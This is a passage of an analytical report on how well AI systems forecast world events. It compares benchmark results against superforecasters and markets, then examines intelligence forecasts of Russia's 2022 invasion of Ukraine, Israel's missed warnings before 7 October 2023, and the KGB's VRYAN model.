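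Developers can also have a bot forecast the same past event repeatedly. They give it only the data that existed at the time and change its instructions to see whether the forecast improves (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Human forecasters can't do this because they can't forget the outcome. But a language model may have learned the outcome in training, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research showing that asking a model to pretend it doesn't know does not reliably solve this problem. A system that has practised on past events may therefore look better than it is, and only questions about the future can show how well it forecasts.

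### What extra data adds

Mantic, a British startup, gives its AI specialised, paywalled datasets that the public models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily read. This is a small version of the central system's strategy of knowing things its rivals do not.

So far there is little public evidence of how much it helps. In the tournament that Metaculus ran in spring 2026, Mantic's bot came fourth out of 173. The winner, GreeneiBot2, relied on commercial news searches and general-purpose models, according to its maker. It averaged 18.9 points a question and Mantic's bot 16.0, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be luck. The tournament also didn't test the datasets, which would require Mantic to run the same system on the same questions with and without them.

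Using several sources may help an AI forecaster more than having exclusive access to one. In Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a summary of lessons from its tournaments, prize-winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. No single search provider gave a consistent advantage. The link between the number of sources and winning is only a correlation, and people who connect several sources may also build better bots in other ways.

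ForecastBench offers a much cleaner comparison for one piece of data, the price in a prediction market. It runs some basic language models twice on the same questions, with and without that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, reports the results on an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The price improved their scores more than everything they had learned in training, presumably because it already combined the research of many people with money at stake. A system like Cassi's, which has search tools these basic models lacked, would probably gain less from the price.

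An owner who collects private data therefore has to judge how much they add to prices that any rival can look up. The owner's lead in software may be modest too. Metaculus estimates that good surrounding software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasters. The owner may keep some lead by switching to newer models as well, but a competitor could close most of the gap by waiting for the next release or hiring the same supplier. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the suppliers' quickest buyers, and that one supplier, Mantic, has worked for the British government and forecasts new regulations for a large American company.

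### The scores against people

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Software generates half of them, called dataset questions, from regularly updated records of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The p-values for the difference were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want one below 0.05 before they claim a difference. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because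 a small gap could have gone undetected. Cassi's system also ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions, which no other AI system known to the institute had done before.

Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters more directly. It asks ten professionals and a large number of bots the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It then compares the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten leading bots, chosen by their scores on other questions. A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

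| Tournament | Bots' average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 could mean that the professionals gave the true answer a 61% probability and the bots gave it 50%. A score of −0.26 could mean that the professionals gave it 50.1% and the bots 50%.

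The latest result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The bots were 20 points behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, so they improved greatly within about a year. Wilson warns that the small further improvement between spring and summer 2026 could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Including more bots did not help, and the combined forecast of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weak ones lowered the score.

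In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that language models given a standard prompt, without elaborate software around them, could outperform professional forecasters by mid-2027.

The Metaculus Cup is less rigorous but better known. Each season, hundreds of people and bots answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, humans came first and second and Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September 2026, an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. With so many entrants and so few questions, the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches. The Cup's results agree with those of the other two tests but would be weak evidence on their own.

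### Old forecasts and easy lookups

Good Judgment, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the ForecastBench result eight days after it appeared. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared improving machines with an old record of human performance. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare them. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so that forecasters get credit for beating the market rather than for getting easy questions.

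The adjustment is sensible, but it rests on few human forecasts. Dominus counts 39 superforecasters and 57 market questions with known answers. On those questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, because many top forecasters now use AI in their own research. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

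This criticism mostly does not apply to Metaculus's tournaments, because the professionals and the bots answered the same questions in the same season. Two organisations using different questions and different human forecasters have found AI and humans nearly equal, so the old baseline is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Good Judgment also complains that many market questions are data lookups. Its examples, taken from the institute's footnotes, are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system that reads sports statistics and climate records quickly could do well on both without much insight into what people will decide. The institute had presented market questions as the harder test because they often require judgment about one-off events.

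Metaculus's spring results slightly support Good Judgment's view. The bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus cautions against reading much into this, since there were only 21 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones.

### Beating the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. An entrant can therefore get a respectable score by copying that price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

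Dominus therefore tested whether any forecaster had improved on the price. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of forecasters tested.

That correction is needed because some forecasters in any large group will look good by luck. About 90 of the 527 were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of those 90 could really beat it, about two would appear to on an ordinary test. Two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' combined forecast (p = 0.017).

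Dominus argues that an uncorrected test is justified for the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument is fairly good for the superforecasters, whose role as the benchmark was fixed from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had scored well on the leaderboard. Most of those scores came from the same questions that Dominus then used to test it.

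Some AI companies also claim to have made money in prediction markets, which nobody can do for long by copying the market price. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, another forecasting startup, increased a $100,000 portfolio by 6% between June and September 2026, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was the sixth-best in the history of Kalshi, a large American prediction market. With millions of people trading, somebody will make a very large profit by luck, and newspapers write about the winners. FutureSearch's modest gain could also be luck. These profits suggest that AI can sometimes beat the market, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

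For an owner who wants an advantage over rivals, the comparison with the market matters more than the comparison with superforecasters. A system that always repeated the market price would have an excellent Brier score but would give its owner no information that rivals could not get themselves. The same limitation applies to the human experts these systems have caught up with, whose lead over the market is small and uncertain. But a market exists only where enough people want to bet. Most of what a company's board or an army's general staff will discuss next week has no market, so an accurate forecaster would have no public price to beat there.

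### Forecasts for choosing an action

Most questions in the competitions are about whether something will happen. But an owner deciding what to do needs a conditional forecast, such as whether a rival will cut its price if the owner does.

AI systems seem to be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten, which spoke with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute found a significant gap when it tested the AI systems available about a year before November 2026. The models sometimes appeared to misunderstand the condition. The researchers expect gradual improvement. They would not guess whether current systems are better or worse than an average intelligent person, but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test.

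Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an AI forecaster's owner about what to do. Suppose countries that impose sanctions on a neighbour often end up at war with it. The chance of war given sanctions is then high, but the sanctions may not cause the wars, because governments may impose them mainly on neighbours that were already preparing to attack. The owner needs a causal forecast, which estimates how the chance of war would change if the government imposed sanctions and everything else stayed the same.

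One approach is to forecast what would happen under many combinations of circumstances, then compare the forecasts that differ only in the owner's choice. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI with more computing time. At least one company does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The approach can fail if the forecaster has not thought of an important circumstance or cannot see it, as with a secret decision to attack.

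Causal forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once. The institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a free computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. This should show whether a system can tell causes from coincidences, although civilisations in Freeciv are much simpler than real states.

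Astral Codex Ten adds that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Different AI abilities tend to advance together, so several wrong forecasts might stem from a single large mistake and not prove that the method is broken. But an AI company should probably not assume that a system with a good record on elections will be equally good at predicting how far rival companies will get next year.

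### A war as it unfolded

Li and colleagues tested language models on a subject much closer to a rival's decisions. The war between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, after the models' training had ended, so they could not have memorised what happened. At each of 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, the researchers gave the models the news articles published so far, a pool that grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and asked for an analysis and a probability. There were 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

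The day before the first strikes, the models weighed a huge American military deployment against reports of progress in talks in Geneva. All of them saw a serious risk of war. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a low probability, arguing that the deployment had become hard to reverse without a loss of credibility. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the talks more weight and treated the deployment largely as pressure on Iran. Claude's assessment turned out better, but a single event is not enough to establish that it is the better forecaster, or that the American government could not have chosen differently.

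A short war in June 2025 had ended with a weak Iranian response. When asked about the new strikes, several models explained why that precedent might no longer hold. In Payne's simulations, by contrast, Claude and Gemini had trusted an opponent's record of restraint too much.

Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics. The models described, for instance, how insurers could close a shipping route by refusing to cover the ships, even if nobody blocked it. Their forecasts differed more on what individual governments would do. Gemini rated Britain as fairly likely to join the war, apparently because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to Britain's decision not to take part in the first strikes, and Claude also cited the absence of British warships in the Gulf.

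This evidence is mainly qualitative. The researchers read the answers and chose passages to illustrate patterns, and they explicitly decline to treat the study as a forecasting benchmark. They also chose the 11 moments after living through the events, with help from people in the region who recalled what had mattered most. A forecaster on 28 February would have had to work out which questions to ask. The model may also have seen later news. One answer that the study places on 28 February already mentions the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's own timeline dates to 3 March. The researchers may only have misplaced the quotation, but if the model did see later news, its foresight would be less impressive.

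### How accurate could a forecaster become?

If AI systems have just caught up with the best human forecasters, they may soon be far ahead of them, or they may level off because there is little left to predict. Daniel Reeves argues for the second possibility. He co-wrote a 2010 study that compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on sports results and box-office revenue. The markets' typical error was only 3% to 6% lower than the models'. Perhaps the models had already captured most of what anyone could know in advance, and the rest was close to chance.

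Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Nobody would watch a contest with a predictable winner. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and repeated their calculation for American football games between a strong team and a weak one. Even in these games, the best market predicted the margin of victory only slightly better than a model that used just the teams' win-loss records and which team was playing at home. The market missed by about 13.0 points and the model by 13.5, compared with 15.1 for a model that used only which team was playing at home.

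Alexander's better evidence comes from Metaculus, where professionals do 0.13 better on the Brier score than a forecaster who always says 50%. In the sports data, the markets do 0.04 better than such a forecaster. World events must therefore be more predictable than sport in some sense, though part of the difference may come from base rates alone. If one event in five happens, always saying 20% does 0.09 better than always saying 50%.

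He then estimates how good a forecaster could possibly become. Imagine a prediction market that stands at 50%, and an event that does in fact happen. Alexander asks what probability the best possible AI would have given it, on average, and gets three answers from three analogies:

- 54%, if the AI improves on people as much as the markets in Reeves's study improved on statistical models.
- 56%, if it beats Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety (on its own account) beats ordinary professionals.
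- 62%, if the best people are as far from perfect forecasting as chess champions are from perfect chess, which he puts at a handicap of three pawns.

These are rough guesses. Alexander says he did some of the arithmetic on a napkin and relied increasingly on AI for it. He gives about a 70% chance that AI systems will go far beyond top humans and a 30% chance that they will plateau near human level.

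A move from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but the figure is an average that hides larger differences. Take 100 questions on which the market says 50%, and suppose 50 of the events happen. A well-calibrated AI might say 64% for half of the questions and 36% for the other half. Of the 50 events it rates at 64%, 32 happen, and of the 50 it rates at 36%, 18 happen. Its average forecast for the events that happened is then

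(32 × 64% + 18 × 36%) / 50 ≈ 54%

So where market prices implied even odds, an AI could pick the right side 64% of the time at the bottom of Alexander's range and about three-quarters of the time at the top. An investor with many such bets would become rich, at least until the market adjusted. A government facing one crisis would gain much less, because the AI would still be wrong in a quarter to a third of such cases and the government could not spread that risk over many bets.

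Part of the limit may come from chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences until they dominate the outcome. Jeffrey Heninger has argued, in work for the research group AI Impacts, that chaos would constrain even a superintelligent forecaster. Collecting more data may not help much, because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Suppose a measurement error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend it to twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more.

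Weather behaves roughly like this, but human affairs only partly do. A bullet that misses a president by an inch can change a decade of politics, but if a lorry breaks down, a supermarket orders another delivery and little changes. Chaos is a reason to expect a limit on forecasting international politics, but nobody knows how quickly small errors grow there, so we can't tell where the limit is.

Neither argument shows much about whether an AI could forecast a plan that a rival has already made. The date of a planned attack, for example, is hard to forecast from newspapers mainly because the people who know it are hiding it.

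### How few of the questions concern secrets

According to organisers and journalists, competitors have had to forecast, for example, how many cars Tesla would deliver, who would win elections in Nepal, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, and where the Pope would travel. Competitors also had to forecast whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing and whether the United States would attack Iran. Only these last two questions clearly depend on a decision that a small group might want to keep secret. The examples are not a representative sample, but they are consistent with ForecastBench, which takes half its questions directly from public statistics.

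Even on the question about Iran, the American government had no reason to study Cassi's search queries and plant misleading documents for it to find, whereas a government that knew its rival relied on such a system would. Metaculus also reports the bots' results by the form of the answer, such as numerical, so the results don't show how the bots did when somebody was trying to deceive them.

Giving extra weight to the status quo improves scores in these competitions, since most dramatic events that people ask about do not happen. But it could be a weakness against a rival preparing a surprise attack, who would want the forecaster to expect no change.

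## Two intelligence forecasts: Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

Few questions in public forecasting competitions concern a plan that someone is trying to hide, but intelligence services face such questions constantly. Two recent cases have become unusually public. The United States forecast Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine and announced its forecast in advance. Israel did not foresee the attack of 7 October 2023 by Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, although the Israeli army had a copy of the attack plan.

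### The build-up around Ukraine

In April 2021, American intelligence detected large numbers of Russian troops moving towards the Ukrainian border. Most of them later returned to their bases, but some soldiers and equipment stayed behind, which would make a second mobilisation quicker. Officials told The Intercept (2022) that Russia did little to conceal these deployments. President Vladimir Putin's intentions were much harder to determine.

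By December, the Americans knew about Russia's plans as well as its troop movements. An official described plans for an offensive early in 2022 with 100 battalion tactical groups and about 175,000 personnel. *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023) collects press reports that American agencies had penetrated Russia's political leadership, spy services and army at several levels, and had intercepted messages in which Russian officials worried that a large invasion would cost more than Putin realised.

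Even so, the Americans distinguished Russia's plan to invade from a decision to carry it out. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in December that Putin had not yet made up his mind. The forecast became firm only in the week before the invasion, when American intelligence learned that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed. President Joe Biden then told reporters he was "convinced" that Putin had decided on war, as RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* recounts. The invasion began on 24 February.

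The exact date was harder to forecast. Biden had told allies that the attack might come on 16 February, eight days before it did. A confident forecast of invasion by the 16th would have scored badly, but it would have scored well if its deadline had been the end of the month. The eight days made little difference to a government that was shipping missiles or moving an embassy.

### Why the Americans published the forecast

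The United States and Britain released much of this intelligence as they received it. According to Huminski, they mainly wanted to convince doubtful allies that the threat was real, though they hoped to deter Russia as well. They also wanted to spoil Russian deceptions in advance. For example, American officials disclosed a Russian plan to fake a video as a pretext for war. Russia may have dropped some of these schemes because of the warnings, but nobody can check what it would have done otherwise.

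Many allies remained sceptical. They remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and Washington did not show them all of its raw intelligence. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began. Ukraine's own government doubted that Russia would attack Kyiv.

General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, later explained the French mistake. He said his analysts had expected a conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but Putin apparently did not see it. To forecast a rival's decision, an analyst needs to know what the rival believes, including any false beliefs.

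This also helps explain why publication did not stop the attack. Revealing a plan ruins it if the plan depends on secrecy, but Putin's depended largely on a big army beating a smaller one. The Americans threatened serious consequences, which Putin could weigh against the quick victory he expected. Fortune (2022) reported that a month into the war, American officials concluded that his senior advisers were "afraid to tell him the truth". If they had been as afraid before the invasion, the warnings may have made little impression on him. Huminski thinks almost nothing short of Ukraine's surrender would have changed his mind.

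Publishing such specific intelligence also gave Russia a reason to look for the agents and the weaknesses in its communications that had made the disclosures possible. Huminski has no doubt that Russia would do so.

### The forecast that Kyiv would fall

The Americans also forecast how the war would go, but did so badly. They predicted in intelligence reports that Kyiv would fall in a week or two at most. Because of these predictions, the government secretly withdrew some key intelligence assets from Ukraine, according to The Intercept (2022). The CIA was already planning how to support an insurgency after a Russian victory. In May, Senator Angus King asked the intelligence chiefs why they had predicted that the war would be over in 14 days. By then it had lasted nearly 12 weeks, as the South China Morning Post noted.

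Analysts can count tanks in satellite images much more easily than they can judge how well soldiers will fight. Sentinel Colorado describes a private briefing, weeks before the invasion, at which somebody asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would resist like Winston Churchill or flee like Ashraf Ghani, who had left Afghanistan as the Taliban took Kabul.

Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight because he thought they were poorly prepared. He admitted that this was "a bad assessment", according to TribLive's *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit* (2022). He told senators that the agency had also failed to see the "hollow force" behind Russia's numbers, with too few experienced sergeants and too little leadership training, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The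 State Department's analysts were more optimistic about Ukraine, but they also overestimated Russia, according to the broadcaster KTVZ.

Six months before the invasion, American intelligence had made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan. It expected the government's forces to hold out for months, according to the Washington Examiner's *US officials concede errors on 'will to fight' in Afghanistan and Ukraine*. The analysts may have overcorrected in Ukraine. No simple rule, such as assuming that armies collapse faster than expected, would have fixed both forecasts.

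According to PBS, King argued that a better forecast would have let the United States help Ukraine earlier. That seems plausible, since a government that expects Kyiv to fall within days has less reason to send weapons there. But the correct forecast of the invasion gave allies time to prepare, and Huminski credits it with at least laying the foundation for a faster response.

### Israel and the Jericho Wall plan

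The attack of 7 October killed more than 1,200 people, and Hamas and its allies took 251 hostages, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Hamas had begun discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel. The resulting plan, later known as Jericho Wall, was to launch a surprise assault on the Israeli division around Gaza and take hostages.

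The German broadcaster DW attributes the plan mainly to Yahya Sinwar, who became head of Hamas in Gaza in 2017. Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* attributes it to another commander, Raad Saad, who developed it in response to an underground barrier Israel was building. If so, blocking one route of attack encouraged Hamas to look for another.

Accounts also differ on when Israel obtained the plan. Ynetnews gives 2018, the news agency JNS gives 2022, and DW reports that military intelligence was unaware of it in May 2021. Israel may have obtained an early version well before the detailed one.

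Two senior commanders saw a document in May 2022 that described how 4,000 fighters would overwhelm the border defences and reach Israeli cities. They did not know whether it was a concrete plan, and the army treated it as a "future idea", Israel National News reports. When officers discussed it that November, the army still assumed that Hamas could send about 70 fighters across the border, but about 5,600 attackers came in 2023. Planners had expected a ground attack from at most eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60, according to DW.

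Some analysts took the plan seriously. A sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, saw that Hamas's training matched it. "It is no longer a plan only on paper," the sergeant emailed senior intelligence officers, according to the American defence research institute IDA. Yet Ynetnews reports that Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks after the war began, although he had previously headed both military intelligence and the southern command.

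### Why the army dismissed the warnings

After 11 days of fighting in May 2021, Israeli commanders believed that heavy losses had deterred Hamas. They thought it had no interest in a large war, and that the high-tech border barrier would stop any attack, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army report reveals years of misreading Hamas*. The army has since admitted that it fundamentally misunderstood Hamas, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Hamas had encouraged the mistake by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared to invade.

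Reassuring evidence is unreliable when the rival controls it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance of attack and gets ten reports that Hamas wants calm, each twice as likely if no attack is coming as if one is. If she treats the reports as independent, her estimate falls to about 0.02%. But if Hamas would send the signals behind all ten reports whether or not it meant to attack, the reports are not evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 20%.

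The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had a final warning shortly before the attack, when it noticed that a number of SIM cards had become active. Its agents dismissed the warning because a similar number had become active at the same time the year before, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

This use of a base rate is reasonable if the earlier activation was harmless. But Ynetnews reports that Hamas had also planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays in 2022, then postponed the attack to get its elite force ready. The apparent false alarm may have been preparation for the postponed attack, in which case the agents were wrong to count it as evidence of safety.

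At 4:30 a.m. on 7 October, the head of the Shin Bet briefed his deputies on the worrying signs. A team went south to prepare for a possible infiltration, but it was far too small to stop the Hamas attack that followed.

More precautions could have been justified even if the commanders thought an attack was unlikely. A precaution that imposes a burden C and would prevent a loss L is worth taking when the probability of an attack exceeds C/L. If the loss prevented is 500 times the burden of a night on full alert, a commander should order the alert at any probability above 0.2%. But near that threshold, he would face almost 500 false alarms for every real attack, and soldiers may stop taking the alarms seriously. A stronger permanent defence avoids this problem because it does not depend on a forecast. The army's investigators found that its defence had relied too heavily on early warning.

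### How good is the evidence?

Most of these findings come from the army's investigations of itself. In November 2025, an expert panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of them. It judged nine thorough, 11 partial or lacking in conclusions, and five poor, according to Ynetnews. The inquiry into the army's beliefs about Hamas was one of the 11. The panel still agreed on the central point, naming a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall as one of six main causes of the disaster, according to the journalist Yaakov Lappin.

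Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* describes a separate review of how the army handled the plan. That review did not cover political leaders either, and in March 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was still refusing to allow a state commission of inquiry. The public therefore knows more about the mistakes made by army officers than about those made by ministers.

Hindsight also makes Jericho Wall look more conspicuous than it was. Armed groups write many plans they never carry out. To judge the analysts fairly, one would need to know how many other plans they had correctly dismissed.

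### Where the forecasts succeeded and failed

The table compares the three forecasts at each of the four steps from data to lasting advantage.

| Step | Will Russia invade? | Will Kyiv fall quickly? | Will Hamas attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Success: troop movements, intercepts, sources in the leadership | Failure: too little on morale and the quality of Russian units | Mostly success: the plan, the training, the SIM cards |
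| Forecast | Success, though the date was uncertain | Failure | Failure |
| Act | Partial success: allies prepared, but Russia still attacked | Harmful: the US withdrew assets and may have held back aid | Failure: a small team went south |
| Keep the advantage | Uncertain: Russia could look for the sources | No advantage to keep | Failure: Hamas planned around the barrier and exploited Israel's beliefs |

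Better data on Ukrainian morale might have improved the forecast about Kyiv. It is less clear that more data would have helped Israel, whose army already had the most important document but did not believe it.

### What AI could add

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, makes a cautious case for using AI in such work. It concluded that no AI system could yet predict geopolitical crises reliably. The report dates from April 2025, before AI systems matched superforecasters on public questions, but the two obstacles it names are still serious. Wars are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and even excellent secret intelligence may not reveal what a leader will decide.

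They recommend AI mainly for tracking signs of growing risk and working out what might follow once a crisis has started. They compare this to watching dry wood pile up in a forest and predicting the path of a fire, without knowing when somebody will strike the match. Used this way, AI might have helped to monitor the Russian build-up and produced scenarios in which Ukraine held out, though an analyst would still have had to judge how likely those scenarios were.

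Measured results would be more convincing than such possibilities. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention that the company Rhombus Power used AI to make "reportedly accurate" predictions of the invasion of Ukraine, and that the American military's Raven Sentry system predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. One correct prediction of an invasion proves little, and judging either system would require knowing how many attacks it missed and how many it predicted that never happened.

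In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) are more confident that AI can give one side an advantage. Robert Grossman is a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman is a strategist at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the United States. They argue that armies should compete for "analytic superiority", which means getting more from data and models than the adversary while damaging the adversary's ability to do the same. In Iraq in 2007, for example, an NSA system combined intercepts, satellite images and reports from raids, and got information to soldiers in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks.

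Grossman and Goldman think that an adequate model in daily use is worth more than a better one still in the laboratory. In Israel's case, even a fairly simple system might have compared each Hamas exercise with Jericho Wall and sent the matches to the chief of staff, regardless of the rank of the analyst who first noticed them, but he would still have had to believe them. And if the army had trained the system on its own past assessments, the system might have repeated their mistaken conclusion that Hamas was deterred.

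In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could be used more ambitiously, to infer secrets from information that nobody protects. In an extreme case, it might roughly reconstruct a cabinet's private discussion without any spying. OpenAI has a commercial interest in persuading governments that AI will matter this much, but Pruet and colleagues present both this possibility and how well AI will forecast behaviour as open questions.

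Such an AI might have worked out how Putin saw Ukraine, which the French analysts failed to do. It could not have detected a decision he had not yet made. It would also have had trouble judging Hamas's intentions, because Hamas was deliberately producing misleading public evidence about them.

### Why surprise may persist

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, thinks AI will not eliminate surprise. He gives several reasons in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) and makes a related argument in the journal *International Security*.

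One problem is that the necessary data may be missing, as they often are for a closed country such as North Korea. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States stopped flying its U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. The Soviet Union had never done anything like placing offensive missiles there, so CIA analysts, who had no photographs, concluded that it had not done so. Brenner expects an AI trained only on historical data to make the same kind of mistake.

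Language models made this mistake in Payne's simulated crises, but several avoided it when researchers asked them about the 2026 war with Iran. So current models can at least question a precedent, though they may not do so reliably.

False data are harder to handle because a rival can produce them deliberately. Grossman and Goldman recommend poisoning an adversary's data, and warn that the adversary can do the same. Researchers who tested popular chatbots in 2025 found them repeating false stories from pro-Russian websites, though the researchers disagreed about how common this was. The risk is probably greatest on subjects that few reliable pages cover, such as secret military plans. A system that treated a thousand planted articles as independent would repeat the analyst's mistake with the ten reports on a much larger scale. Checking where each item came from would help, but a careful rival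 would use sources that look unrelated.

Brenner also argues that AI cannot overcome closed minds. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it would. Brenner adds that a more humanlike AI would have its own biases and defend its own point of view. That may be true, but a biased system can still be wrong less often than the people it advises. A second opinion with different biases could be useful in itself, if someone listens to it.

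His best argument is that governments adjust to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain. Rivals will also have their own AI systems, and may get better at concealing their moves as others get better at forecasting them. Grossman and Goldman describe the same process in the war in Ukraine. In 2024, Ukraine used AI to guide drones to their targets after Russian jamming had cut their radio links. By 2025, Russia had regained an advantage with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which nobody could jam.

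Brenner accepts that hours or days of extra warning are valuable. In Israel's case, even one more day could have saved many lives if commanders had believed the warning. AI may therefore be very useful for warning without ending surprise, and a side that falls far behind might face more surprises than before. Pruet and colleagues point out that many military operations contain traps, moves that look good until one thinks several steps further ahead. If only one side's AI can plan that far, that side can set traps the other will not see.

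A clearer view of a rival can sometimes make war more likely. Pruet and colleagues note that poor awareness can make a government fear an attack and strike first, but that better awareness can encourage it to attack because it sees that it can win.

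## VRYAN: the KGB's computer model of the balance of power

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, had a computer model, VRYAN, that was meant to show when the danger was becoming serious. It is perhaps the nearest historical precedent for a central system that monitors a rival. It combined a huge amount of data and ran for years, and its results went to the top of the government.

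Most of what the public knows about VRYAN comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government kept the report secret until 2015, when it released a redacted version. The Board had not seen the model's data, and much of its description of the model is second-hand.

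### How the model worked

In the late 1970s, the KGB told the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer. Western technology was advancing too fast, and relations with the United States had become too complicated. The KGB put VRYAN into service in 1979. According to the Board's sources, it worked roughly as follows:

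1. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data. Economists and military experts helped, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.
2. The program weighted some 40,000 items and combined them into an overall measure of economic, military and political power.
3. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, which it fixed at 100.
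4. The KGB sent reports based on the results to the Politburo once a month.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The reading in 1984 |
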